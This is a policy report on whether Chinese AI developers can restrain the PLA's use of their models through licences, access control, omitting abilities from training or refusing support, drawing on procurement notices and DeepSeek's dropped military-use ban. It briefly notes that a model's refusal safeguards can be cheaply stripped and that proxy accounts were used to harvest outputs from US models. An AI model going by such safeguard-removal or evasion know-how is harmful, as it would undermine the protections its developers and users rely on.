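# Whether Chinese AI developers can restrain military use of their models

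## The question and the means a developer has

In May 2026 China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), invited comments on a project to run commercial AI models on an internal military network with no internet connection. The notice named four model families (DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax), which the PLA meant to use to write software and build agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own).

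Could the companies that made these models have prevented this? The notice comes from an investigation by two committees of the US House of Representatives, summarised in IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). A procurement notice does not show that a unit has fielded what it asks for, and the committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. Still, the project makes sense only if a supplier can obtain all four models and install them on systems their makers have no connection to.

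The developers are companies with large civilian businesses. They include DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou; Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, which makes Qwen; Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi; MiniMax, which sells models under its own name; Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, which makes GLM; and the search company Baidu, which makes Ernie. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) counts these six and Tencent as China's leading developers. The PLA has good reason to turn to them because, as far as McFaul and Bresnick can tell in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, commercial laboratories rather than the government are building the most capable Chinese models.

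### Hosted models and open-weight models

A developer's ability to restrain a military user depends mainly on where the model runs. Users of a hosted model send their requests over the internet to servers that the developer controls. The weights, the numerical values that the model learned in training, stay on those servers. The developer can read or filter the requests and can close the user's account at any time.

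The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) reserves "fully open-source" for models whose makers also release the code and the training data. After publishing the weights, the developer learns nothing about how they are used unless somebody tells it. Airbnb told the House investigators that it ran customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on computers in the United States for customer support, and that it had neither paid a Chinese developer nor signed an agreement with one. Alibaba does not see those customers' questions, and it would not see those of a PLA unit running Qwen on its own computers. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) points out that nobody can recall published weights,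 and once people have modified the files and passed them on, neither the developer nor the regulator can see where they went.

Cheung and Wang describe an argument by two Chinese legal scholars, Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei, about the risks to a state of relying on closed models. A foreign closed model sends data abroad, escapes oversight, and leaves the user dependent on a supplier who can cut off the service. Switching to a Chinese closed model solves the first two problems, but the supplier can still cut off the service. The military can work entirely offline and tune the model on classified data only if it has the weights. The PLA therefore has a standing reason to avoid models that leave the developer with the power to restrain it.

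This is not unique to China. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* (Dahlgren, 2024) made much the same case to the Pentagon, arguing that open weights would let it run models on its own infrastructure, have several vendors compete to retune and maintain them, and avoid certifying an outside developer.

Many companies offer both open and closed models. Alibaba has published most of the Qwen family but kept Qwen 3 Max on its own servers, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, keeps its Doubao models closed. According to Scientific American, OpenAI and Google also offer open-weight families but keep their most capable systems as controlled services. A Chinese firm can lose business by closing a model. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said in an interview that Cheung and Wang cite that the company has to be open to get into the American market at all, because customers there will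 not accept its hosted service.

### Four means of restraint

A developer that wants to keep a military from using its model can forbid military use in its terms, control who gets access, train the model without certain abilities, or refuse to sell, adapt or support it.

The easiest step for a developer is to forbid military use. MiniMax (2026) did so in the licence for its M2.7 model, whose users agree not to "assist with, engage in or otherwise support any military purpose" or let others do so. The ban extends to modified versions, and its wording is very broad. On a plain reading, a military clinic would breach it by using M2.7 to help write medical records and assist with clinical decisions, the tasks for which the PLA sought DeepSeek or Qwen in July 2026.

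MiniMax could act on a breach only if it learned of it. A public procurement notice might reveal the user, but if the model ran on an isolated network, MiniMax would have no other sign of its use. Modified copies are even harder to trace. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in its joint report with the House's select committee on China, describes how a user can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. MiniMax would then need a court or an arbitrator with power over the user. Another MiniMax licence sends disputes to arbitration in Singapore, but arbitrators can't enforce their own awards, so a company with an award against a PLA unit would have to ask a Chinese court to enforce it.

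Licence terms do deter people who worry about breaking them. On the M2.7 page at Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, users who could not tell whether their work was permitted wrote that they might move to other models. They worried mostly about the licence's limits on commercial use, but some also complained that the military ban clashes with free-software licences, which allow any use. An integrator, meaning a company that builds a system for a customer around someone else's model, might be as careful if it had civilian clients and a reputation to lose. A developer can only invoke a term that it has written, however. The MIT licence is a short text that permits any use, so military use does not breach it. DeepSeek once banned military use but has dropped the ban.

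Control of access is a much stronger tool while the model stays on the developer's servers. The developer can require proof of identity, refuse whole classes of customers, look for suspicious patterns in requests and cut users off, all without going to court. But it has to know who its users are. Federal investigations that the House Homeland Security Committee cites found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models, and a military institute could hide its identity in the same way.

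Even when a developer keeps a model's weights private, others can train their own models on its answers, which is called distillation. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which found that Chinese military researchers had trained domestic systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. A distilled model imitates only some of the original's behaviour, whereas a unit with the weights has the original. Access control cannot restrict a model that is already public, so the developer has to choose it before release.

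Leaving an ability out of a model is the only restraint that stays in place wherever the weights are copied. Moonshot tried this when it removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The developer does not need to monitor users or go to court, and the method works equally well on an isolated network. It does require that the dangerous ability be separable from the useful ones and that users cannot easily restore it.

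Much of what the PLA has asked for cannot be separated from a model's ordinary abilities. McFaul and Bresnick, who study PLA purchasing at Georgetown University, describe an August 2025 request for a DeepSeek system to translate, extract key information, answer questions, draft documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. A developer could not remove translation and summarisation from a language model and still have a product. Hacking ability and knowledge of how to make biological or chemical weapons are better candidates for removal.

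How easily a military can restore an ability depends largely on whether the developer removed it or only trained the model to refuse. A model trained to refuse still has the ability, and the House Homeland Security Committee estimates that stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's newest open-weight model takes a few thousand dollars of computing. Teaching a model something it never learned costs more and takes longer, because it requires suitable data and further training. But a military has specialist data, and it wants the weights partly so that it can train on that data. Leaving an ability out probably delays a well-equipped army more than it stops one, and is a greater obstacle to users with less money.

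A developer can refuse to sell its models to the military, tune them, send engineers or help when the system breaks. This restrains the customer only if it cannot get the work done elsewhere, and for open-weight models it usually can. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of documents on a PLA procurement platform, from a six-month period, that called for tools built on DeepSeek's models. Private companies won most of the contracts. One of the biggest went to 100 Trust, a Shanxi firm that is cleared for classified work and whose machines run mainly on Huawei chips. DeepSeek need not have taken part in any of these contracts.

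A developer's refusal to help may still have some effect where a model is hard to adapt to military use. Cheung and Lau cite experts at a PLA artillery academy who judged DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small autonomous platforms, and evaluations by defence institutes that found unsteady response times and results that were hard to reproduce. The people who trained a model are likely to be the best at fixing such faults, so without their help the PLA might get a worse system, or the same system later. A developer that stopped publishing new models would also leave military integrators with an ageing one, but it would deny the new models to every other user as well.

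### Able, willing, allowed

Arguments about Chinese models and the PLA often conflate three questions: whether a developer is able to restrain military use, whether it is willing to, and whether the state would allow it. Each question needs different evidence, and a single fact, such as Qwen running on a military network, is consistent with several combinations of answers. Alibaba might object but have no means of stopping it, have the means but no objection, or have been told by the state not to ask about it.

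A developer's ability to restrain military use is mostly settled when it releases a model's weights. Before then it can use all four means. Afterwards it has only the licence terms, whatever it left out of the training, and the option of withholding its help. A developer that says it cannot control what people do with the weights is right, but it created that situation by releasing them. The situation may also suit the developer, because a firm whose models are free to download may never have to refuse a request from the military.

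A developer's willingness to restrain military use is harder to judge. MiniMax's licence bans such use, but Ryan Lee, a company representative, did not mention it when defending the licence on the Hugging Face page. Lee said that other companies had been hosting poor versions of the models under MiniMax's name, that the firm wanted to balance open-source values against a sustainable business, and that some colleagues had opposed publishing the weights at all. The omission does not make the clause less binding, but the clause is little evidence that MiniMax would spend money or political favour to enforce it. There is even less evidence about DeepSeek. According to the report in The Jerusalem Post, neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese defence ministry responded when Reuters asked about military uses of the company's AI. DeepSeek's silence is consistent with approving of military use, objecting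 to it, or having decided that the subject is dangerous.

Whether a developer is allowed to refuse military use of its models depends on the state. American firms face this question too, as Anthropic has with the Pentagon. In China, the question involves both the law and the state's policy of military-civil fusion. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, notes that makers of open-weight models remain subject to the National Intelligence Law, which can require them to assist the state's intelligence work.

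Military-civil fusion is China's policy of making civilian technology and firms serve military needs, and of passing military technology to the civilian sector. Much of it works by inducement, and The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, reporting on Georgetown research, lists subsidies and tax incentives among the tools. McFaul and Bresnick identify two channels through which the PLA draws on civilian AI: contracts with companies outside the traditional defence industry, and the adoption of open models. The policy affects developers very differently in each, because a contract requires a willing or at least compliant supplier, while the PLA can adopt an open model without anyone's consent. Cheung and Lau write that, given military-civil fusion, the PLA's use of DeepSeek was only a matter of time. They are probably right, but their prediction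 would hold even if DeepSeek's founders disliked the idea.

The state may also narrow what firms can publish. Cheung and Wang report that China's Ministry of Commerce has called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Chen Bing, a scholar at Nankai University, has proposed a tiered scheme: a filing procedure for ordinary open models, export controls and a security assessment for frontier ones, and in principle no open release for technology that bears on national security. None of this is law yet. If it became law, a developer could again see many of its users, because they would have to use its servers. The PLA would be the exception, because such rules protect national security as Beijing defines it, and the army would be better placed than any other customer to ask for its own copy of the weights.

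## DeepSeek's licence and its dropped ban on military use

From October 2023 until January 2025, DeepSeek published its main models under a licence that forbade military use. It then began moving them to the MIT licence, which allows such use. The licence text and the dates are public, so it is possible to work out what the ban could have achieved if DeepSeek had kept it.

### The text of the ban

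Version 1.0 of DeepSeek's licence, dated 23 October 2023, gives users a free and permanent right to copy, modify and distribute the model (DeepSeek, 2023). In return, users agree to avoid eleven kinds of use listed in Attachment A. One is "For military use in any way". Others include breaking the law, exploiting children, spreading falsehoods in order to harm people, and making fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights.

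DeepSeek did not define "military use". The ban depends on the use, whoever the user is, so a civilian laboratory that tuned a model to pick targets would breach it. It is less clear whether the ban covers a military clinic's paperwork, though the words "in any way" suggest it does.

DeepSeek said in an FAQ that it had adapted the licence from OpenRAIL, a family of licences that allow everything except a list of harmful uses. DeepSeek seems to have added the military ban itself. The OpenRAIL licence released with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 has much the same list but doesn't mention military use. That list also bans medical advice and uses in law enforcement, and DeepSeek's includes neither. Since DeepSeek edited the template, the military ban was probably deliberate.

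Two clauses extended the ban beyond the first person to download the model. Clause 5 required users to follow the restrictions in Attachment A and to require the same of everyone who used the model through them. Clause 4a required anyone who passed the model on, or hosted it for others, to include the restrictions in the contract as an enforceable term and to tell the recipient about them. For example, if a software firm tuned DeepSeek's model to read legal documents and sold the result to a dealer, who sold it to an army unit, the firm had to bind the dealer to the restrictions and the dealer had to bind the unit. The firm could choose its own licence for the tuned version and keep its weights private, but it had to keep the restrictions, which also covered models distilled from DeepSeek's.

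Large companies took notice of these terms. Tencent Cloud's *Open Source License Statement* (2025) told customers that any use of DeepSeek's models had to comply strictly with their licences, and linked to the licence that contains the ban.

In clause 7 DeepSeek reserved the right to restrict use that broke the licence, "remotely or otherwise". It could do this on its own servers, but not on a machine where somebody else had downloaded the weights. Clause 14 put the agreement under Chinese law and gave the courts of Hangzhou, DeepSeek's home city, exclusive jurisdiction over disputes. This would make it easier to sue a Chinese contractor, because DeepSeek could do so at home and would not need a foreign judgment or arbitration award.

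### Which models carried it

DeepSeek's repositories usually contained two licences. DeepSeek noted on the page for its DeepSeek LLM models that the code was under the MIT licence, while the weights were under the company's own model licence. Some commentators saw only the MIT licence and wrongly described V3, the general-purpose model released in December 2024, as an MIT model from the start.

DeepSeek put its own licence on an early coding model on 28 October, five days after the date on the licence text (DeepSeek, 2023). It attached the same licence to V2-Lite in May (DeepSeek, 2024) and to V2.5 in September. V3, released on 26 December, also came with a separate licence file for the weights (DeepSeek, 2024).

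DeepSeek made the change on 20 January 2025 with R1, its reasoning model. It announced a "License Update" that put both the code and the weights under the MIT licence, and tagged the R1 repository accordingly. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported on 24 March that a new version of V3 had also appeared under MIT instead of the custom licence, and DeepSeek (2025) confirmed this the next day.

For those two months, DeepSeek banned military use of V3 but permitted it for R1, which it had built on V3. DeepSeek could do this because it owned V3. Anyone else who had built a model on V3 would have had to keep the ban.

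DeepSeek has released everything since under the MIT licence. Alibaba Cloud's *开源模型协议条款说明*, a list of the licences on open models, gives MIT for V3.1, V3.2 and V4, and DeepSeek (2026) documented the same licence for the weights and code of V4, released on 24 April. Alibaba Cloud still lists the original V3 under the old licence, so the ban formally remains in force for those weights. But a military user could argue that DeepSeek promised in January 2025 to put all its repositories under MIT, or could download a newer and better version.

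### The reason DeepSeek gave

DeepSeek attributed its switch to the MIT licence to convenience. In its press release for R1, which appears in English in Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*, it said experience had shown that non-standard licences "may increase the cognitive burden on developers". It added that the MIT licence placed no restrictions on commercial use and required no application.

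The old licence had already offered most of that. DeepSeek had told developers in its FAQ that they could use the models commercially, free of charge and without registering. The switch removed Attachment A and the duty to pass it on, and the press release mentions neither. It does not mention military use either, so it gives no reason for dropping the ban.

The stated reason is believable, because a company's lawyers already know the MIT text and would have to read a custom licence line by line. But the press release is also consistent with DeepSeek having found the ban awkward or forgotten about it.

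DeepSeek could have kept the ban for its hosted service, where it could enforce the rule. The current English terms for that service do not mention military use. Its general terms, updated on 27 March, bar "dangerous purposes" that may seriously harm health, society or the economy, and they allow the company to review users' behaviour by technical means (DeepSeek, 2026). DeepSeek could stretch the clause on dangerous purposes to cover weapons work, but is not obliged to.

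DeepSeek's *DSeek Open Platform Terms of Service* (2026), which apply to developers who build products on its interface, allow the company to close an account without notice if it believes the customer has broken the terms. They also bar supply to parties on export-control lists where such laws apply, though a Chinese contractor would probably deny that American lists apply to it. The rules on using DeepSeek's name are much more detailed. A customer may not call itself a "certified integrator" or display DeepSeek's name in bidding documents in a way that suggests a partnership. If it does, DeepSeek may end the agreement, keep the customer's unspent balance and demand a public correction. A contractor bidding for army work could therefore lose its account for exaggerating its ties to DeepSeek, but the terms do not address whom it was bidding to supply.

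None of this reaches a contractor that downloads the weights, since V4's weights come under the MIT licence alone.

### If the ban still applied

Suppose V4 carried the old licence and a PLA institute hired an integrator to tune the model and install it on an isolated network.

DeepSeek would do best to sue the integrator. Clause 5 counts fine-tuning, training and evaluating as use, so the integrator would breach the licence on its own premises before it delivered anything. It would breach the licence again if its contract with the institute left out the restrictions. The institute would also be in breach, because the licence binds any individual or legal entity that exercises the permissions in it. But an integrator has other customers and a bank account, and a court can act against it without establishing what happens inside a military network.

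The integrator would have a fair defence, because DeepSeek wrote in its FAQ that developers could use its open models for "any lawful purpose", and supplying the army is lawful in China. DeepSeek would answer that the same FAQ refers readers to Attachment A for the restrictions, and that a specific ban outweighs a general permission.

Before any of this, DeepSeek would have to find out that its model was being put to military use. It required no registration, so it has no list of users to check, and like MiniMax it would depend on public traces such as procurement notices and advertising. *DeepSeek 军用场景智能化应用白皮书* (2025), a white paper on military applications of DeepSeek by the Chinese company Landship, promotes the model for analysing intelligence, working out battle plans and generating operational orders. A developer looking for integrators could start with companies that advertise in this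 way.

A brochure does not prove that the company installed anything or show which version it used. Ropes & Gray's *DeepSeek* (2025) warned foreign companies that a user who sued DeepSeek in China could not use pre-trial discovery, the procedure by which American litigants make each other hand over documents. DeepSeek would face the same obstacle as a plaintiff. The integrator and the army would hold the documents needed to prove a breach, and could treat them as secret.

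Chinese courts have enforced open-source licences. The best-known case, Luohe v. Fengling, concerned the GPL, a licence that lets anyone reuse a program if they publish the source code of what they build from it. A company had used Luohe's code in its app without publishing the app's source code. In 2021 the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court treated the GPL as a contract and held that the company had lost its licence by breaking this condition and had infringed copyright. A Hangzhou court would therefore be unlikely to dismiss DeepSeek's licence merely because nobody had signed it.

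Under the GPL, a user who breaks the terms loses the right to use the software, so continued use infringes copyright. DeepSeek's copyright licence, by contrast, is "irrevocable", and no clause ends it for misuse. Users lose rights only if they sue over patents, and then only the patent rights the licence gave them. A military user could therefore argue that it had broken a promise but still held a valid licence. DeepSeek might reply that China's Civil Code lets one party end a contract when the other's breach defeats its purpose. It would then have to persuade the court that preventing military use was a purpose of the agreement. It would also have to show that copyright protects weights at all, since a training process, not a human author, set their values.

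Even if DeepSeek won in court, the remedies would be weak. It gave the model away and disclaimed any share of users' profits, so it would have lost no fees. If the court found infringement, it could award up to 5 million yuan under China's Copyright Law without proof of the exact loss, which might hurt a small integrator. The court could also order the defendants to stop using the model, but nobody outside the army could check whether they had stopped using it on an isolated network, and the institute could switch to another developer's model the same day.

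Enforcing the ban would require a judge willing to rule that a private company may keep its product from the PLA. The Communist Party leads the courts as well as the army. A judge unwilling to rule that way could find that the ban conflicted with the public interest or with companies' national defence duties under Chinese law. Clause 13 would make this easy, because it keeps the rest of the licence in force if a court strikes out one provision.

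DeepSeek would probably never have sued to enforce its ban on military use, and its FAQ didn't explain how to report breaches or what the company would do about them. But the ban put off cautious integrators, and if DeepSeek had kept it, the company could truthfully tell American officials that military users of its models were breaking its terms.

DeepSeek could ban military use in the licence for its next model, but anyone who already has a copy of V4 would still have permission to use it for anything.

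### The terms of other Chinese models

Of the other models the PLA has asked for, only MiniMax's M2.7 has terms that clearly bar the military from using it. Moonshot added clauses to its Kimi licences, but those quoted by the programmer Willison (2026) are about money and attribution.

| Models | Licence | Restrictions on use |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) | DeepSeek's own | Eleven banned uses, including military use |
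| DeepSeek R1, V3.1, V3.2, V4 | MIT | None |
| Qwen open models of July 2025 | Apache 2.0 | None |
| GLM-4.5 to GLM-5.1 | MIT | None |
| Kimi K2 and K2.5 | Modified MIT | Products with over 100 million monthly users, or over $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot's own | Companies that sell access to models need a separate agreement once group revenue passes $20 million in 12 months |
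| MiniMax M2.7 | MiniMax's own | Limits on commercial use; no military use |

Apache 2.0, like MIT, is a permissive licence that lets users choose their purpose. Alibaba and Zhipu have therefore given the PLA the same permission as everyone else to use the Qwen and GLM models listed. The K2 clause would not apply to a military institute, which has no monthly revenue and no consumer product. The K3 clause might apply to a very large cloud company that rented the model to the army, but it would apply equally if the customer were a bank.

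Zhipu, like DeepSeek, has dropped its ban on military use. Its licence for ChatGLM-6B, a small chatbot model from March 2023, excluded commercial, military and illegal purposes, but the licences for its current models exclude no uses. MiniMax added a ban on military use in the terms for M2.7. Alibaba Cloud lists MiniMax's earlier M2.1 and M2.5 under a modified MIT licence, and an integrator worried about the ban can still use those models.

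Moonshot and MiniMax have shown that Chinese developers will give up the simplicity of the MIT licence when they have a reason to. Moonshot wanted to be credited, and later paid, by big companies. This weakens the idea that DeepSeek had to drop its ban for developers' convenience, although a clause that affects only the largest firms burdens far fewer people than a list of eleven forbidden uses.

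### Whether a licence should restrict uses at all

The Open Source Initiative maintains the standard definition of open-source software, under which a licence may not stop anyone from using a program in a particular field of endeavour. Attachment A does not meet that definition, and the European Open Source AI Index lists DeepSeek's licence as not approved by the Initiative.

The rule has practical reasons behind it. If the author of each software component forbade the uses he or she disliked, a product made of fifty components would have to comply with fifty lists of restrictions, some of them vague. A university with a defence grant would need a lawyer to tell it whether "military use in any way" covered its work. On this view, a ban burdens honest users but does little to stop an army, which would take the model anyway if it wanted it.

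DeepSeek defended use restrictions in the preamble to its own licence. It wrote that models bring large benefits but also raise concerns about misuse, so it had prohibited "very specific scenarios" to have something to enforce if misuse occurred, and left everything else open. Defenders of responsible-use licences can add that the GPL also imposes conditions and passes them on to downstream users, and that it is worth having although some companies ignore it. A developer that wants restrictions can also stop calling its models open source. Willison gives Moonshot credit for doing this with K3, which it describes only as "open weight".

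The reply is good when the users are companies with something to lose, as Tencent Cloud's notice to its customers suggests. It is much weaker for military users, because a contractor whose main customer is the PLA has little to fear from a civil suit over a model it downloaded for free.

Developers could answer the complaint about fifty different lists by agreeing on one wording, which lawyers would need to read only once. OpenRAIL could have served as that common text, but DeepSeek rewrote its list of banned uses and MiniMax drafted its own military clause.

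## How the Chinese military buys and uses DeepSeek and Qwen

DeepSeek stopped forbidding military use of its models in January 2025, and signs of military interest appeared within weeks. In February the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that uses DeepSeek and can carry out combat-support tasks on its own at 50 kilometres an hour, according to a Reuters investigation that the Taipei Times ran in October. In March a PLA unit in Anhui province asked suppliers for a DeepSeek-equipped system for training its cyber personnel. In June, Haver (2025) judged in *Artificial Eyes*, a study for the security company Recorded Future, that the PLA had "very likely rapidly adopted" DeepSeek's models earlier that year.

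The new licence probably had little to do with the sudden demand for DeepSeek. It came with R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous, and that fame explains the demand well enough. Alibaba had also put most of its open Qwen models under permissive licences, yet Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen. The military was also interested in commercial models before R1. In October 2024, a unit wanted Zhipu's GLM models for an office network.

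The public evidence consists of PLA procurement notices, papers and patents by military researchers, and contractors' advertising. The notices are the most informative, because a unit must describe the product it wants well enough for suppliers to bid.

### What the units asked for

McFaul and Bresnick and the House investigators have between them described ten notices that name both a Chinese model and a purpose.

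| Date | Models named | What the unit wanted | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | GLM | A model to run and adapt on a military office network | IANS |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek and others | A cyber range in Anhui | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek, Qwen | Chips for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling | McFaul and Bresnick |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, document work, flight-path analysis | McFaul and Bresnick |
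| No date given | DeepSeek | Command and control of a group of unmanned vehicles | McFaul and Bresnick |
| No date given | DeepSeek | Propaganda and "psychological attack" | McFaul and Bresnick |
| January 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen | Servers for a command information system | IANS |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | Writing software and building agents offline | IANS |
| 2 July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Medical records and help with clinical decisions | IANS |
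| 10 July, probably 2026 | DeepSeek | A cyber range | IANS |

Much of this is clerical work that the developer's ordinary product can do, as it does for law firms and hospitals. The language model probably plays a supporting role even in the flight-path request, since other software has to track the aircraft before a model can answer questions about them.

The request for control of unmanned vehicles is closer to combat. McFaul and Bresnick think such a system could help coordinate drone swarms. The Taipei Times reports that Beihang University, known for military aviation research, has applied to patent the use of DeepSeek to improve a swarm's decisions against small, slow, low-flying targets. A patent application does not show that a system has been built, though, and Reuters could not establish whether all the products in the documents it read had been built.

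The May 2025 request is unusual because it gives the sizes of the models. A PLA laboratory wanted sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which American export controls cover, to work with a DeepSeek model of 70 billion parameters and a Qwen model of 32 billion. (Parameters are the numerical values that make up a model's weights.) DeepSeek's main models are about ten times larger. The 70-billion version is probably the one DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. So the laboratory had most likely chosen a small, partly American model that it could run and retrain on a handful of machines.

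The two cyber-range entries may describe a single project. A cyber range is a closed network on which people practise attacking and defending computer systems. McFaul and Bresnick date their notice to March 2025, place it in Anhui, and give its title as "Cybersecurity Professional Capability Generation Support System". They quote two of the capabilities the unit wanted, "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The House committees quote the same two phrases from a notice of 10 July, which was also for a cyber range and also named DeepSeek. IANS, reporting the committees' findings, gives no year for that date, which in a news story normally means the current year, here 2026.

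If the year was 2025, the July notice could easily be a second round of the Anhui purchase, since the PLA publishes more than one notice for some projects. If it was 2026, another unit may have copied the wording, or the first purchase may have failed and the unit tried again. A date may also be wrong. Until the two documents can be compared, they are best treated as one piece of evidence that the PLA wants DeepSeek for cyber training, and neither shows that a cyber range with DeepSeek in it exists.

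### How many notices there are

Reuters counted a dozen tenders, while Cheung and Lau, writing for the Jamestown Foundation in the same month, found dozens of documents. They found more even though they covered only six months and Reuters looked at a longer period. Part of the difference is that Reuters counted tenders it had seen itself and could not verify every one that Jamestown reported. The two may also have counted different things. One purchase can produce several documents, such as a request for comments, a tender and the announcement of a winner, so dozens of documents may represent far fewer purchases.

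The Reuters and Jamestown counts are not independent, since Jamestown gave Reuters its study before publication. *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (Sun, 2026) overstates the number, referring to hundreds of tenders specific to DeepSeek in the Jamestown analysis. Reuters wrote that Cheung had read several hundred PLA tenders, and Jamestown reported that only dozens of documents called for DeepSeek.

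Dozens of documents are a tiny part of what the PLA publishes. Cheung and Lau estimate that the platform carries around 25,000 notices a day, or about 4.5 million in six months. If "dozens" means sixty, one notice in 75,000 named DeepSeek. Most of the others presumably have nothing to do with software, so a comparison with AI purchases is fairer. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) covers more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024, or about 2,250 every six months. Sixty would be nearly 3 per cent of that. The share is rough, because the figures come from different years and the paper's broad definition of AI includes drones, virtual reality and smart manufacturing.

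That collection is the largest, but it stops in December 2024, a few weeks before R1 appeared, so it shows what the PLA wanted just before DeepSeek became the obvious choice. Units were already asking for systems built on "large foundation models" that could combine video, images, speech, text and code. Most requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which the paper interprets as a sign of experimentation and prototyping, and none was for a major weapons system. The paper does not count requests by technique or task, because many notices were too vague or covered several at once. It also omits references to individual notices, which are sensitive and no longer online, so outsiders cannot check its interpretation.

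McFaul and Bresnick extended this work in April 2026 using documents from the previous three years. They quote the requests for DeepSeek but do not say how many requests named it. They promised a fuller study of the PLA's purchases of language models, but it was not among the September 2026 reports on the website of CSET, their research centre at Georgetown.

Haver drew on a wider mix of sources, including PLA newspapers, academic papers, patents and company websites. These are good evidence of what military researchers think, but weaker evidence of what units have. Haver concluded that the PLA is "likely" using DeepSeek for intelligence work based on a defence contractor's claim to have supplied a DeepSeek-based model for analysing public information. Haver warns that companies selling such tools have a reason to exaggerate how well they work.

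The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (November 2026) has the newest records, but PLA purchasing was a side issue in the inquiry, whose stated subject was the use of Chinese models in American companies' products. None of the five findings that the House Homeland Security Committee lists from the joint report is about what the PLA buys. The chairmen want Washington to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work, so they had every reason to pick the most alarming notices. The examples may not be typical, but they are real, since the PLA wrote the notices.

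All of these studies miss classified purchases, which never reach the public platform. They may also make the PLA look more dependent on new suppliers than it is. Probasco and colleagues note that the PLA publishes requests there largely to attract companies that have not worked with it before, while an established supplier's secret contract leaves no public record.

### From a free download to a military network

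A contractor downloads the weights of a DeepSeek or Qwen model and loads them onto servers. It may train the model further on a military unit's documents. It then connects the model to the unit's databases, installs the system inside the unit's network and maintains it. The model's developer takes no part in this work.

Shanxi 100 Trust, the integrator with some of the largest of these contracts, has 266 employees and its head office in Taiyuan, in northern China. According to Cheung and Lau, it is the only wholly private firm in a state-backed programme to replace foreign computing products with Chinese ones. It earns a significant share of its revenue from defence contracts worth tens of millions of yuan, all for AI hardware. The army pays for the machines, and the model on them is free. DeepSeek gets no money from such a sale, so it cannot prevent one by refusing payment.

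Another integrator, DataExa, launched a military language model called Tianji in 2023 and advertises it for planning missions, allocating forces and compiling intelligence. *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM* reports that customers can add DeepSeek to it and can choose among sizes of 7, 14, 72 and more than 130 billion parameters. The largest seems to need six of Huawei's Ascend chips with 64 gigabytes of memory each. Together these hold 384 gigabytes, enough for a model of 130 billion parameters, which takes up about 260 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A unit could therefore run the whole system in one room with no outside connection.

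The model sizes DataExa lists also suggest that it may have built Tianji from Qwen and GLM. Alibaba released Qwen models of exactly 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters in 2023, and a 130-billion-parameter GLM model came out in 2022. The match isn't proof, because DataExa may have trained its own models at popular sizes. But if it did build Tianji from Qwen and GLM, customers would see only the Tianji name, and counts of notices that mention Qwen would understate how much the PLA uses Qwen.

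Some models pass through two companies before reaching the army. Landship, whose white paper promotes DeepSeek for military work, builds AI systems into military vehicles, including Norinco's. If Landship used a DeepSeek model in a Norinco vehicle, it would download the public model and Norinco would supply the vehicle to the army.

The PLA has many AI contractors to choose from. CSET studied 338 companies, universities and institutes that had won AI-related contracts from the PLA, and close to three-quarters reported no state ownership. These private firms won 764 contracts, about three each, and two-thirds of the firms were founded after 2010. If a developer persuaded ten integrators to turn down military work, the PLA would still have hundreds of other contractors.

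Sun gives two reasons why private firms do so well. First, when everyone can download the same model, the contract goes to whoever can adapt and deliver it fastest, and small firms are quick. Second, now that American export controls have made Nvidia's chips hard to get, private firms depend on the state for computing power, so they want to show that they are politically reliable by working for the army. The first reason fits the short deadlines that Probasco and colleagues found. The second is an inference about motives, and most of the 338 firms may simply want the money. If it is right, though, no developer's disapproval could outweigh integrators' reason to seek military contracts.

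The PLA has more power over these firms than any developer does. On 8 February 2026 the procurement department of its Cyberspace Force banned 100 Trust from all military purchasing for a year because it had submitted falsified documents in a bid. The ban covered every service branch and extended to the company's legal representative and its bidding agent. Sun sees this as evidence that demand for military AI has outgrown the supply of firms able to deliver it, and argues that the number of contracts is a poor measure of what the army can do. The ban also suggests that a unit may know little about what it has bought.

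Huawei's chips matter most to Beijing in this route because they free the army from American suppliers, but the switch is incomplete. In patent filings from the two years to October 2025, Reuters identified 35 applications by the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and a group of defence-linked universities that cited Nvidia's A100 chip, and 15 that cited Huawei's Ascend. Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, told Reuters that using restricted chips for military purposes would be a "nonstarter" without support, software or maintenance. He has an interest in saying so, and the patents suggest that researchers manage without that help. Unlike a chip, which wears out and needs spare parts, a copied model runs for as long as somebody has a machine for it.

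### The May 2026 notice and the four means of restraint

Suppose that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax had all read the May notice on the day it appeared and wanted to stop the project.

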